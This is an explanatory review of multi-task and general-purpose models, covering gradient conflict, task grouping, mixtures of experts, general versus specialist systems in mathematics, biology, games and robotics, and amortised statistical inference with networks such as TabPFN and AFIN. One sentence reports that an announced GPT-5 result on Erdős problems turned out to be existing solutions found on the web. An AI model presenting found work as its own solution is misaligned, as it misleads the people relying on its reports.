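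More recent work has reopened the argument. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) introduces a method called MOSEL that beat plain training, special methods and separate networks without extra computation. The tests used small artificial images that each contain two digits or items of clothing. The theory behind weighted sums also has a gap. Some choice of coefficients reaches each point on the trade-off curve if every loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) warns that such guarantees don't transfer cleanly to training a language model on several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The 2022 experiments didn't cover this kind of training.

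### Which tasks belong together

Even a well-tuned mixture of tasks may help some and hurt others. Caruana trained a network to predict what a robot would sense after moving 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres. Compared with separate networks, joint training cut the error by about 11% at 8 metres and 10% at 4 metres, but raised it by 3% at 1 metre, though that increase was not statistically significant. He conjectured that hard tasks gain most because they have the most room for improvement. He advised keeping the easy task in the joint network to help the others, but using a separate network for the easy task's own predictions.

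It is hard to guess which tasks will help each other. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley et al., 2019) studied visual tasks and found notable differences between the pairs that train well together and the pairs in which learning one task first prepares a network for the other. Crawshaw's survey of the field, *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), also treats choosing which tasks to train together as a non-trivial problem in its own right.

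The number of tasks also matters. In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) gave language models an extra round of training on about 50 data sets before fine-tuning them. The extra round made later results worse when it covered only a few tasks. It began to help above roughly 15 tasks, and the benefit kept growing as they added more. This is compatible with Baxter's analysis, which guarantees useful features for unseen tasks only after training on enough different ones.

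Tasks that an expert would consider related may still be poorly suited to being learned together. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, used data on 52,388 alloys with known electrical resistivity, 800 with known hardness, and 840 labelled by whether they can form a glass. All three properties depend on features of the atoms. The table compares a separate network for each task with a joint network that also learned how strongly to link the tasks. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain, recall is the share of glass-forming alloys that the network found, and AUC measures how well the network ranked those alloys above the others.

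| Property | Measure | Separate networks | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistivity | R² | 0.897 | 0.844 |
| Hardness | R² | 0.832 | 0.694 |
| Glass formation | Recall | 0.617 | 0.722 |
| Glass formation | AUC | 0.923 | 0.912 |

Hardness had the fewest examples, so by Baxter's formula it should have gained the most from sharing, but its predictions worsened the most. Kang's explanation is that hardness and resistivity depend on an alloy's composition through different kinds of equation, so features that suit one don't suit the other. He contrasts this with a study of superalloys in which all six properties came from the same area of physics and joint training improved predictions by 37.5%. Recall on glass formation improved, but AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff, fell slightly, so the joint network may just have predicted "yes" more often.

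With PCGrad, the joint network's R² for hardness rose to 0.855, slightly above the separate network's. The reason is unclear, because Kang measured angles of 66 to 75 degrees between the tasks' gradients, and PCGrad changes gradients only when the angle exceeds 90. The gradients may have conflicted more in individual batches than these angles indicate, or PCGrad may have helped by reducing overfitting, as Kurin and colleagues would expect.

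### Capacity and redundancy

Dalla Riva's theorem, in the previous section, says that one model can match every specialist if it keeps all the distinctions that the tasks need. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, works out what happens when it doesn't have room for them. Let Z be the shared representation, Y_t the correct answer on task t, and C the most information, in bits, that Z can hold about the input. Then

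Σ I(Z; Y_t) ≤ C + TC, with TC = Σ H(Y_t) − H(Y₁, …, Y_T),

where both sums run over the T tasks. I(Z; Y_t) is the information that Z carries about the answer to task t, and H measures uncertainty. TC, the total correlation, measures how much the answers overlap, and it is zero if they are independent of one another.

Suppose a model must answer ten yes/no questions about each patient, and "yes" and "no" are equally common for each. If the answers are independent, TC is 0, and a representation with room for 4 bits can carry at most 4 bits about all ten answers. It could store four answers, leaving the model to guess the other six. If all ten questions always have the same answer, TC is 10 − 1 = 9, and a single bit is enough to answer them all. The capacity a model needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of unrelated tasks, while redundant tasks add almost nothing. When the representation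 has no room left, adding an unrelated task means losing information about another, however the gradients are handled.

The formula can also help decide when to divide a fixed capacity among groups of tasks. Splitting loses the overlap between answers in different groups, but it may reduce what Khan calls residual coupling, the dependence between answers that the representation leaves unexplained. If the shared and split designs capture the same amount of information about the answers taken together, splitting is better exactly when the reduction in residual coupling exceeds the lost overlap.

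Khan compared ways of sharing weights between tasks in BERT, a small language model from 2018. He kept the model's own weights fixed and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. On twelve emotion labels for short texts, one adapter shared by all the tasks had an AUC of 0.708, while adapters shared within groups of similar tasks, with the same total size, reached 0.821. On eight language tasks that were more varied, grouping raised the average score only from 0.712 to 0.723. At the largest size in that experiment, giving each task its own adapter worked best, at 0.730.

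Lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, however. When Khan made the shared adapter for emotions eight times as large, its AUC fell from 0.744 to 0.682, although extra capacity shouldn't have hurt. Part of the advantage of grouping probably came from easier training.

Another option is to split a model after joint training. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy on a family of related tasks, then fine-tunes several copies on different parts of the family. Some copies improve quickly and others stall or get worse, so the method predicts each copy's progress and divides a limited training budget accordingly. Together the copies cover more tasks, but they no longer share a single set of weights.

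### Experts inside one network

A mixture of experts keeps everything in one network while letting different inputs use different weights. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts usually replaces the feed-forward part with several parallel networks, the experts. For every token x, a router gives each expert i a score p_i(x), runs only the k experts with the highest scores, and outputs

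Σ p_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. If k is 1 and there are eight experts, the layer holds eight times as many feed-forward weights as an ordinary one but uses only an eighth of them on any token. This adds capacity at little extra computing cost per token, and tasks that conflict can train different experts.

Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*, apply the idea to models that both answer questions about images and generate images. They calculate how a small training step of size η on image generation changes the loss on question answering, and get approximately

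η(C₋ − C₊).

This method compares the gradient of every token in one task with the gradient of every token in the other. C₋ is the total for pairs that conflict, and C₊ is the total for pairs that help each other. The paper found that the two tasks conflict overall but many token pairs help each other, so separating the tasks completely would lose that benefit.

Zhang and Tang's design therefore shares the attention parts between the two tasks and splits only the feed-forward parts. One router sends each token to either the understanding experts or the generation experts, and a second router picks one expert from that group. A further expert processes every token, and the layer adds that expert's output, scaled to one fifth. Zhang and Tang train the experts for each task separately before training everything together, and they report better results on both tasks with about the same number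 of active weights per token.

These experts specialise by task because Zhang and Tang trained the first router with task labels. Most large language models with experts let the router learn its own divisions, and the evidence on what it learns is mixed. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, saw no obvious difference in the experts their model used for biology, philosophy and scientific papers, and the choices seemed to follow syntax more than subject. Muennighoff and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, found that some experts handled far more scientific text or computer code than expected by chance. Both studies sorted text by subject or source, and a single subject can involve many tasks, so their results don't show whether tasks such as forecasting and hypothesis testing would be handled by different experts.

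## How have general models fared against specialists in language, science, games and robotics?

General language models have overtaken specialised ones at most work with text and at mathematics, but specialists are still much better at handling objects with a robot. Most of these comparisons are between finished systems that differ in size, data and training, so they are better evidence about which system to use today than about why it performs better.

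### Language and mathematics

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Its training text was about half financial (363 billion tokens) and half general (345 billion). OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared the two on questions that require calculations from financial reports. GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, but the model almost certainly took far more computing power to train than BloombergGPT. The financial text may still have helped BloombergGPT, but not enough to match a much stronger general model on the calculation questions.

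Mathematics followed a similar course a little later. In January 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems by combining a small language model, trained only on artificial geometry proofs, with a program that derives consequences by fixed rules. That July, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Google DeepMind had still specialised its model somewhat, by giving it a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems.

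At the end of 2025, neither general nor specialised systems had done much for research mathematics. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) describes two announcements about problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built for mathematics, took six hours to prove the easier of two versions of one problem. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten others, but the model had found existing solutions on the web.

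A year later the leading results came from general models. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that mathematicians have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

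None of this was a controlled contest, since nobody gave a specialised prover the same computing time and human guidance. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, which may have had extra training in mathematics. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose which two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, after which Claude far outpaced him. Specialised software still checked the proof, which consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a small program can verify every step. Independent groups confirmed it within a day. The general model had taken over the search for a proof, the task for which AlphaProof's designers had built a specialist.

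### Science

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, about 22 billion of which are active for any token. The model answers general questions, writes code and performs more than 100 scientific tasks. The laboratory compared it with Biology-Instruction, a language model for biology, on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both models learned from the same underlying biology data.

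The general model won on 17 of the 21 tasks and averaged 52.45, against the specialist's 39.24. The widest gap was in predicting how brightly a protein glows, where the general model scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. A score that low suggests the specialist had barely learned the task, so beating it is weak evidence of the general model's strength. The next widest gap was in classifying enzymes by function (72.70 against 19.79). These two tasks account for almost half of the total difference, and on the other 19 the general model led by an average of 7.8 points. The specialist was clearly better at identifying families of RNA (63.09 against 34.50) and at predicting whether an RNA and a protein interact (74.26 against 58.51).

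The laboratory credits the model's larger size and stronger general reasoning, but the comparison can't separate the two. The laboratory had also rewritten the biological data in more fluent prose. The comparison doesn't include a trillion-parameter model trained only on biology, which would show whether the general training mattered. The "specialist" was a single model covering all 21 tasks, so the comparison was between a broad generalist and a narrower one.

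On the benchmark that goes with Biology-Instruction, Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5, while the commercial models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 10.2 and 12.0, so general ability without the biological data was not enough. The two commercial models are no longer the latest, however, and Gemini 3 Pro already beat Intern-S1-Pro on questions about microscope images, by 69.0 to 63.3. Intern-S1-Pro also has some specialised features. Its developers put different prefixes on scientific and general training examples to limit negative transfer, and they gave it a separate encoder for long signals such as heart recordings. In one comparison, it beat several general models, most of them small, on all nine signal tasks.

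None of the 21 biology tasks involves predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure, the specialty of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known specialised system in science. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2 placed the atoms of a protein's backbone with a median error of about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because positions that mutate together often touch. It also has layers that push the predicted distances among any three points towards forming a possible triangle. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, and replaces some of the built-in geometry with a diffusion model, the method behind many image generators. AlphaFold has thus become more general in both its tasks and its design, but it still only predicts structures, and Intern-S1-Pro's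 results give no reason to doubt its lead in that.

### Games and simulated control

Gato is an early example of a general agent that did worse than a specialised version of the same model. Reed and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained it on expert demonstrations of 604 tasks, and it reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so on 44.

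Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, came closer to matching specialists, using an agent that learns by playing. They started from UniZero, which learns a world model and plans by searching the futures it predicts. When they trained one UniZero agent on eight Atari games at once, it learned Pong steadily, but its score on the harder game Seaquest rose and then collapsed. At the same time, many of the network's units stopped responding to any input. They tried several remedies, including a method for adjusting conflicting gradients that made each training step about 40% slower. Replacing the transformer's feed-forward parts with a mixture of experts worked best, and they called the resulting agent ScaleZero.

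They then compared one ScaleZero agent with 26 UniZero agents, each trained on one Atari game. The results below use a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 26 single-game UniZero agents | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One UniZero agent for all games | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One ScaleZero agent for all games | 0.39 | 0.16 |

ScaleZero's median is about a quarter lower than the specialists', although the paper describes it as marginally lower. The new design raised the shared agent's mean but left its median unchanged, so the improvement probably came from a minority of games.

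On 18 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, the pattern was reversed. ScaleZero had a lower mean than the specialists (769.7 against 787.2) but a higher median (887.3 against 875.1). Pu and colleagues take the median as a sign of robust performance across most tasks. But in their results, ScaleZero was ahead on only five tasks, tied on two and behind on eleven. Its median could still be higher because the two medians come from different tasks. Most of the losses were small, and one agent replaced 18, though it kept a separate input network for each task. The comparison also leaves out ScaleZero agents trained on single tasks. If the new design helps those too, the loss in performance from sharing one agent across tasks is larger than the loss measured here.

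### Robotics

The clearest recent win for specialists is on BEHAVIOR 2026, a benchmark of 100 simulated household jobs such as cooking hot dogs and installing a modem. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports results from ten attempts at each job. A single policy for all 100 jobs succeeded in 27.2% of attempts, while a collection of policies with the same architecture, each trained on a subset of the jobs, succeeded in 40.6%. On the first 50 jobs, a collection of 25 policies succeeded 37.4% of the time and a single policy 25.6%.

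Specialisation was not the only difference. The researchers used earlier test runs to decide which policy should do each job and with what settings. Choosing the best of several policies for each job would help somewhat even if they had all trained on the same data. The collection also had many more parameters, and the researchers did not match the amount of computing used in training. They say the gain combines the effects of all these differences.

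Broad training was still a useful starting point for making a specialist. In a separate experiment on 12 of the jobs, the researchers varied the weights from which training started. The success rate was 13.3% when training started from a general vision-language model, and 20.8% when that model had first learned to predict robot actions. It was 39.7% when the part of the network that generates movements also came from a policy trained on all 100 jobs.

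In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues connected GPT-6 Astra, an ordinary commercial chatbot, to a simulated two-armed robot without any fine-tuning. At each turn the model received three camera images and the arms' positions, and it chose where the grippers should go next. Conventional software worked out the joint movements. Over 42 tasks with 50 attempts each, Astra succeeded more often than any of 40 policies trained for robots. The table gives success rates in per cent for Astra and the two highest-ranked policies.

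| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 7.3 |
| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

Astra led DM0.5 in only two of the five categories, but by much larger margins than it trailed in the other three. On one task, Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no policy reached 5%. On another, it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. A system that used the best of the three systems for each category would have averaged about 32%, but choosing them this way requires already knowing the results.

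Astra received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it. The trained policies did not have this text, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun them with it. The result also does not hold for chatbots in general, because GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts through the same interface. When the researchers moved Astra to real robots, they had to stop the official test after unsafe movements damaged equipment.

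Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, found the same division when they tested four commercial models on another benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.763 overall, just behind the top trained policy, which scored 0.775. Three of the four models beat every listed policy at following instructions and at spatial reasoning. All four did worse than every listed policy at general manipulation, scoring 0.39 to 0.47 against the policies' 0.63 to 0.66. None could stack bowls, mainly because they repeatedly failed to grasp the rim. The policies' scores came from a public leaderboard and reflect the policies' own training and settings, so small differences in overall score mean little.

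### Why general models win in some fields first

Different problems in language and mathematics share much of their vocabulary, notation and forms of argument, so practice on one often helps with another. Training text is also plentiful. Intern-S1-Pro, for example, continued from its predecessor with six trillion more tokens of training.

The data for BEHAVIOR consist of 20,000 demonstrations lasting about 1,950 hours, but there are far fewer examples of any particular sequence of operations. For example, 30 demonstrations include picking up a drill and putting it in a toolbox, but grouping them by the two preceding operations gives 16 groups, none with more than five examples. By Baxter's formula, sharing should help when data are scarce, and broad pretraining did help. But specialists had the advantage in the final policy, where a general system must fit every job's exact movements with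 the same weights.

Fields also differ in how easily a developer can check an answer. A proof checker reliably judges every attempt, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of them. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), Li, Luo and colleagues point out that robots have no equivalent. Someone has to run the robot or a simulator and then judge what happened, and the judge may be wrong. The best of 13 automatic judges in one benchmark had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. This difference between fields may also limit what the mathematical results imply for other work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

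Precision seems to be a separate obstacle from understanding. Astra often appeared to interpret a task correctly but then lifted an object to the wrong height or approached it at the wrong angle. On matched trials, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when it was given an example of a successful attempt as images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when the example was a written description. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an example adds little if the difficulty is in execution, or that the model copied positions that were wrong for the new scene.

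Specialists are also faster and use less computation. The BEHAVIOR policies issue 30 commands a second and take in a new view of the scene about once a second. A chatbot has to produce a written response before each movement, and in one of Zhang and colleagues' trials Astra missed an object moving along a conveyor belt. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) measured the tokens Astra used on 50 instances of simulated tasks. Direct control took 1.13 billion tokens, or about 23 million per instance. When a small trained policy made many of the movements and Astra corrected it, the total fell to 625 million. This combination succeeded in 48% of attempts on the subset of tasks tested.

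A general model can avoid some of these limits by writing a program that controls the robot. In Li and colleagues' ASPIRE system, a coding agent writes such a program, inspects the camera images from failed attempts and repairs the code. On a benchmark with altered versions of familiar tasks, its tools for tracing failures and its library of past repairs raised average success from 14% to 62%. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Astra wrote a program to play the piano with two simulated hands and refined it over repeated trials. The program sets 45 joint positions 20 times a second, far faster than Astra could choose them itself.

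## Can one pretrained model predict, estimate and test hypotheses on any data set?

Statisticians usually fit a separate model to each data set. In amortised inference, a developer does most of the computation in advance by training a network on millions of simulated data sets. The network then computes the answer to a statistical question about a new data set in a single pass, with no change to its weights. Training takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over every later use. The analyst with 2,000 blood-pressure patients asked for a prediction, an estimate, a simulation and a test. Researchers have built amortised networks for all four tasks, but usually a separate network for each.

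### How simulation teaches a network statistics

The simplest of these networks, the prior-data fitted network (PFN), makes predictions. Training one to predict coin flips means repeating four steps millions of times. A program draws a coin at random, with a probability of heads θ anywhere between 0 and 1. It flips the coin eleven times and hides the last flip. The network reads the other ten and gives a probability that the hidden flip is heads. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss, −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the actual result.

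Now take only the simulated data sets with 7 heads in the first ten flips. They come from coins with many different biases, and the eleventh flip is heads in 8/12 of them, or about 67%. If the network always answers r in this situation, its average loss is

−(2/3) ln r − (1/3) ln(1 − r),

which is smallest at r = 2/3. Answering 0.7, the share of heads in the data, gives a slightly higher loss (0.639 against 0.637). So training pushes the network towards 2/3, which is also what Bayes' rule gives if every bias is equally likely beforehand. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into it.

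The same argument works for any simulator. Let D be the visible data, x the known inputs of a hidden case, p the true distribution of the hidden value among simulated data sets that share D and x, and q the network's output. Then

average loss = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains for any method, and KL(p ‖ q) measures how far q is from p. The network can reduce only the KL term, which is zero when q equals p, the Bayesian prediction. A real network gets close to this on data sets that resemble its training data. It can be badly wrong on data sets that the simulator almost never produces, because errors there barely raise its average loss.

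To estimate the coin's bias, the developer hides θ instead of a flip. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the ideal output is a distribution over θ, Beta(8, 4), whose density is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Its mean is 2/3, and its middle 95% runs from 0.39 to 0.89.

Testing whether the coin is fair requires a simulator that also produces fair coins. Suppose half the simulated coins are exactly fair, the others have a random bias, and the network has to classify each coin as one kind or the other. A fair coin gives 7 heads in 10 flips with probability 120/1,024, or 0.117, and a coin with a random bias does so with probability 1/11, or 0.091. The Bayes factor, which is the second probability divided by the first, is about 0.78 and slightly favours a fair coin. The ideal output is a 56% probability that the coin is fair.

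A classical test instead computes the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this uneven, meaning seven or more of either side. This probability, the two-sided p-value, is 352/1,024, or 0.34. Neither method gives good evidence of bias here, but the Bayes factor also depends on which biased coins are simulated. If they had all favoured heads, with θ between 0.5 and 1, the Bayes factor would have been 1.38, which points towards bias. The p-value would still be 0.34, because it depends only on how fair coins behave.

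### Predicting from tables

A PFN for real tables needs a simulator that can produce something like hospital records, house prices and machine faults. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The simulator first picks a random number of rows and columns, and decides whether the target is a category or a number. It then generates a random diagram of causes and effects, in which each variable is a random function of its causes. Some of these functions are smooth and others have jumps. The simulator uses some variables as columns and one as the target, and leaves the rest out of the table. It discards tables whose target is unpredictable.

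Training uses about 35 million of these tables and roughly 3,000 GPU hours. An analyst then gives the model her labelled rows together with the rows she wants predictions for. The network compares values within each column and across each row, condenses each row into a list of numbers, and uses the labelled rows to make predictions for the unlabelled ones.

In a PFN, the simulator is an explicit version of Wolpert's P(f) that developers can edit. Cheng and colleagues changed the simulator and input layers of an existing model, TabICLv2, and left its later layers mostly unchanged. The new simulator alone raised the model's rating on numerical targets by 228 Elo points. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about three comparisons in four.

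TabPFN, from Prior Labs, is the best-known series of PFNs. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the September release took first place on seven benchmarks, in some cases with a variant that computes for longer. On TabArena, which has 51 data sets, it won 96% of comparisons with the strongest conventional method. It also beat an automated system that tunes and combines many models, in a fifth of the time. With no special training on time series, it forecast better than Prior Labs' previous specialised forecaster, though that was built on an older version of TabPFN.

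These are a company's results for its own product, but university researchers have found similar results with earlier models. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 data sets about loan defaults, and 27 methods on 7 data sets about the resulting losses. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results without any tuning. Their advantage was largest when data were scarce or defaults were rare, which is when knowledge from simulations should help most.

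TabArena draws its test rows at random from the whole table, so it doesn't test how well a model predicts for new groups or later periods. A hospital that buys a prediction model may have contributed no patients to the training data, and a bank wants to catch next month's fraud. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 data sets, some of which test models on whole groups (such as hospitals) or later periods that were left out of training. Three foundation models did well on small tables and random samples, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks beat them on grouped data and on large tables. (Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.) Some of the benchmark's creators work at Prior Labs, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness. The result for large tables is less informative, because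 two of the three models did not run on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, and the benchmark gave them the score of an untuned random forest there.

Prior Labs has since adapted its simulator to grouped tables and tables with many columns or categories. TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first on BeyondArena overall, but tuned combinations of conventional networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large data. TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of those combinations on grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows. In some of the grouped tests, Prior Labs gave its models the group labels, a slight departure from the benchmark's usual procedure. By the end of October, other companies' models were competing for the top places. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison on BeyondArena's numerical targets, the models ahead of TabAbax included Causilo, the Kumo family and TabPFN-3.5.

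*TabBioMed* (2026) compares 21 models on 94 biomedical data sets. At least one foundation model ranked in the top five on 88 of them, but tree-based and classical methods were often among the best too. No single model dominated, and even TabICLv2, one of the leaders, had an average rank of only about 8.

Hospitals with limited computing power may not need the full models. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced half the transformer layers in each of eight foundation models with one linear step. Across 171 data sets, eight of them clinical, the median loss in AUC was at most 0.002. One of the shortened models, TabFM, still beat tuned boosted trees.

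Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, examined hundreds of measurable properties of TabArena's data sets, such as their size and how far the columns duplicate one another. None of these usefully predicted whether a foundation model or a conventional one would perform better. With only 51 data sets, they could easily have missed a weak pattern, and because all the data sets use random splits, they could not test the effect of groups or time. For now an analyst has to try both kinds of model on held-out rows that differ from the training rows in the way that future cases will.

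### Estimating hidden quantities

Scientists often care less about the next observation than about a quantity they can't observe, such as how infectious a disease is. They may have a model that simulates data given such quantities, called its parameters. Estimating the parameters from data usually takes a long computation, and each new data set requires another.

*PriorGuide* (Yang, Rissanen and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that answer more than one kind of question about such a model. The first, Simformer, treats the parameters and the data as a single list. The user supplies a mask marking the known entries, and the network draws random values for the rest. For the coin, the list would contain θ and all the flips. Marking ten flips as known gives draws of θ and of the next flip, and marking θ as known gives simulated flips. Training uses many different masks, so the same weights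 learn to estimate, predict and simulate. The mask is a very simple representation of the task. It can specify which quantities the user wants, but not, for example, that underestimates are worse than overestimates.

Simformer's answers depend on the prior used in training, meaning how often each parameter value came up in the simulations. The second network, the amortized conditioning engine (ACE), lets users supply their own prior along with the data. They draw a histogram for each parameter separately, so they can't express a belief that two parameters tend to be high together. PriorGuide, the paper's own method, adjusts an already trained network using the relation

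new posterior ∝ (new prior / training prior) × old posterior.

Someone who thinks most coins are nearly fair might choose the prior Beta(11, 11). After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior becomes Beta(18, 14), and the probability of another head falls from 67% to 56%. The adjustment fails for parameter values that the training simulations hardly covered, because the old posterior is unreliable there.

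A scientist may also want to change the model itself. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, give their network, AFIN, a description of the model along with the data. Its design generalises a method for updating beliefs about a coin by addition. A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), each head adds 1 to the first number and each tail adds 1 to the second, so 7 heads and 3 tails give Beta(8, 4). Few models can be updated exactly in this way, so AFIN learns to represent the prior and each observation as a list of numbers. It adjusts the lists in light of one another, adds them up and converts the total into a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters.

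A single AFIN network, trained for estimation and with 4.55 million weights, handles three kinds of prior, four kinds of observation and up to 16 parameters. Ko and Domke compared it with a method that estimates parameters by giving simulations of each new problem to TabPFN, a larger network trained for prediction. AFIN was much faster and more accurate. It took about a second, and its error in the average parameter values was 0.053. The TabPFN method took 13 seconds with 1,000 simulations and had an error of 0.242. With 10,000 simulations, it took 115 seconds and had an error of 0.130.

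A single network that covers many models is somewhat less accurate than separate networks. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on models of how people make quick decisions, which estimate, for example, how much evidence a person needs before answering. They compared it with separate networks for five versions of each model. With 32 million simulations, the network that covered all three families of models had errors 4% to 17% larger than the separate networks. Its estimates of individual parameters were close to theirs, but it was worse at capturing how the parameters vary together. More simulations narrow the gap, but adding an entirely new kind of model still requires retraining the network.

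### When real data fall outside the simulations

Real data sets can be larger than the simulated ones used in training. AFIN was trained on simulated data sets with up to 256 observations. Within that range, its 90% intervals contained the true value 87.5% of the time, and with up to 400 observations they contained it 91% of the time. With up to 1,024 observations the figure fell to 57%, so the network became overconfident when more data should have made its estimates more trustworthy.

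Simformer has a similar weakness on long records of a changing system. In *Conditional Diffusion Models for Amortized Bayesian System Identification*, Hänseroth, Wahlström and colleagues (2026) found that Simformer's error in tracking the system's hidden state could grow more than tenfold on records longer than those in training. They modified the network to reflect that each state depends directly only on its neighbours in time, and replaced absolute times with time differences. The modified network kept its accuracy on records five times the training length because it has a more specialised inductive bias, which suits systems that change step by step.

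Some errors can also be corrected afterwards. If the model has a formula for the probability of the data, a program can draw many parameter values from the network's answer and weight each by

(prior × probability of the data) / (density that the network gave it).

With enough draws, the weighted values approach the correct posterior, provided the network's answer covers the region where that posterior lies. Ko and Domke tested this on 12 real data sets, six of them larger than those AFIN was trained on. With up to 500 million draws, which took 2 to 10 seconds per data set, the corrected answers were more accurate than every baseline at the largest compute budget shown.

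This correction does not help if the model is wrong. Suppose each flip of a coin tends to repeat the last. A network trained on independent flips will have learned to ignore their order, so it gives the same 67% chance of heads after HHHHHHHTTT as after HTHHTHHTHH. Its prediction doesn't show that the first sequence looks odd. An ordinary Bayesian calculation with the same model makes the same mistake, but an analyst who writes down the model can see that it assumes independence. In a large simulator such as TabAbax's, the assumptions are harder to see because they are spread over many random functions and rules.

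### Learned hypothesis tests

A network trained to tell two hypotheses apart with log loss learns something close to a classical test. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) explain why in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*. The best output, expressed as log odds, is the log of the likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends on how common each hypothesis was in training. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more true effects than one based on this ratio.

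In one experiment, small transformers received labelled points from two distributions and had to classify which one a new point came from. When the distributions differed in spread, the network was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for an ideal rule that knew the true distributions. When they differed in their centres, the network scored 78.3% and the ideal rule 84.6%. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because the network had to estimate the centres from examples. But when the centres moved much further than they had in training, the correlation between the network's output and the true log likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57, because the network had learned an approximation that fits the training range.

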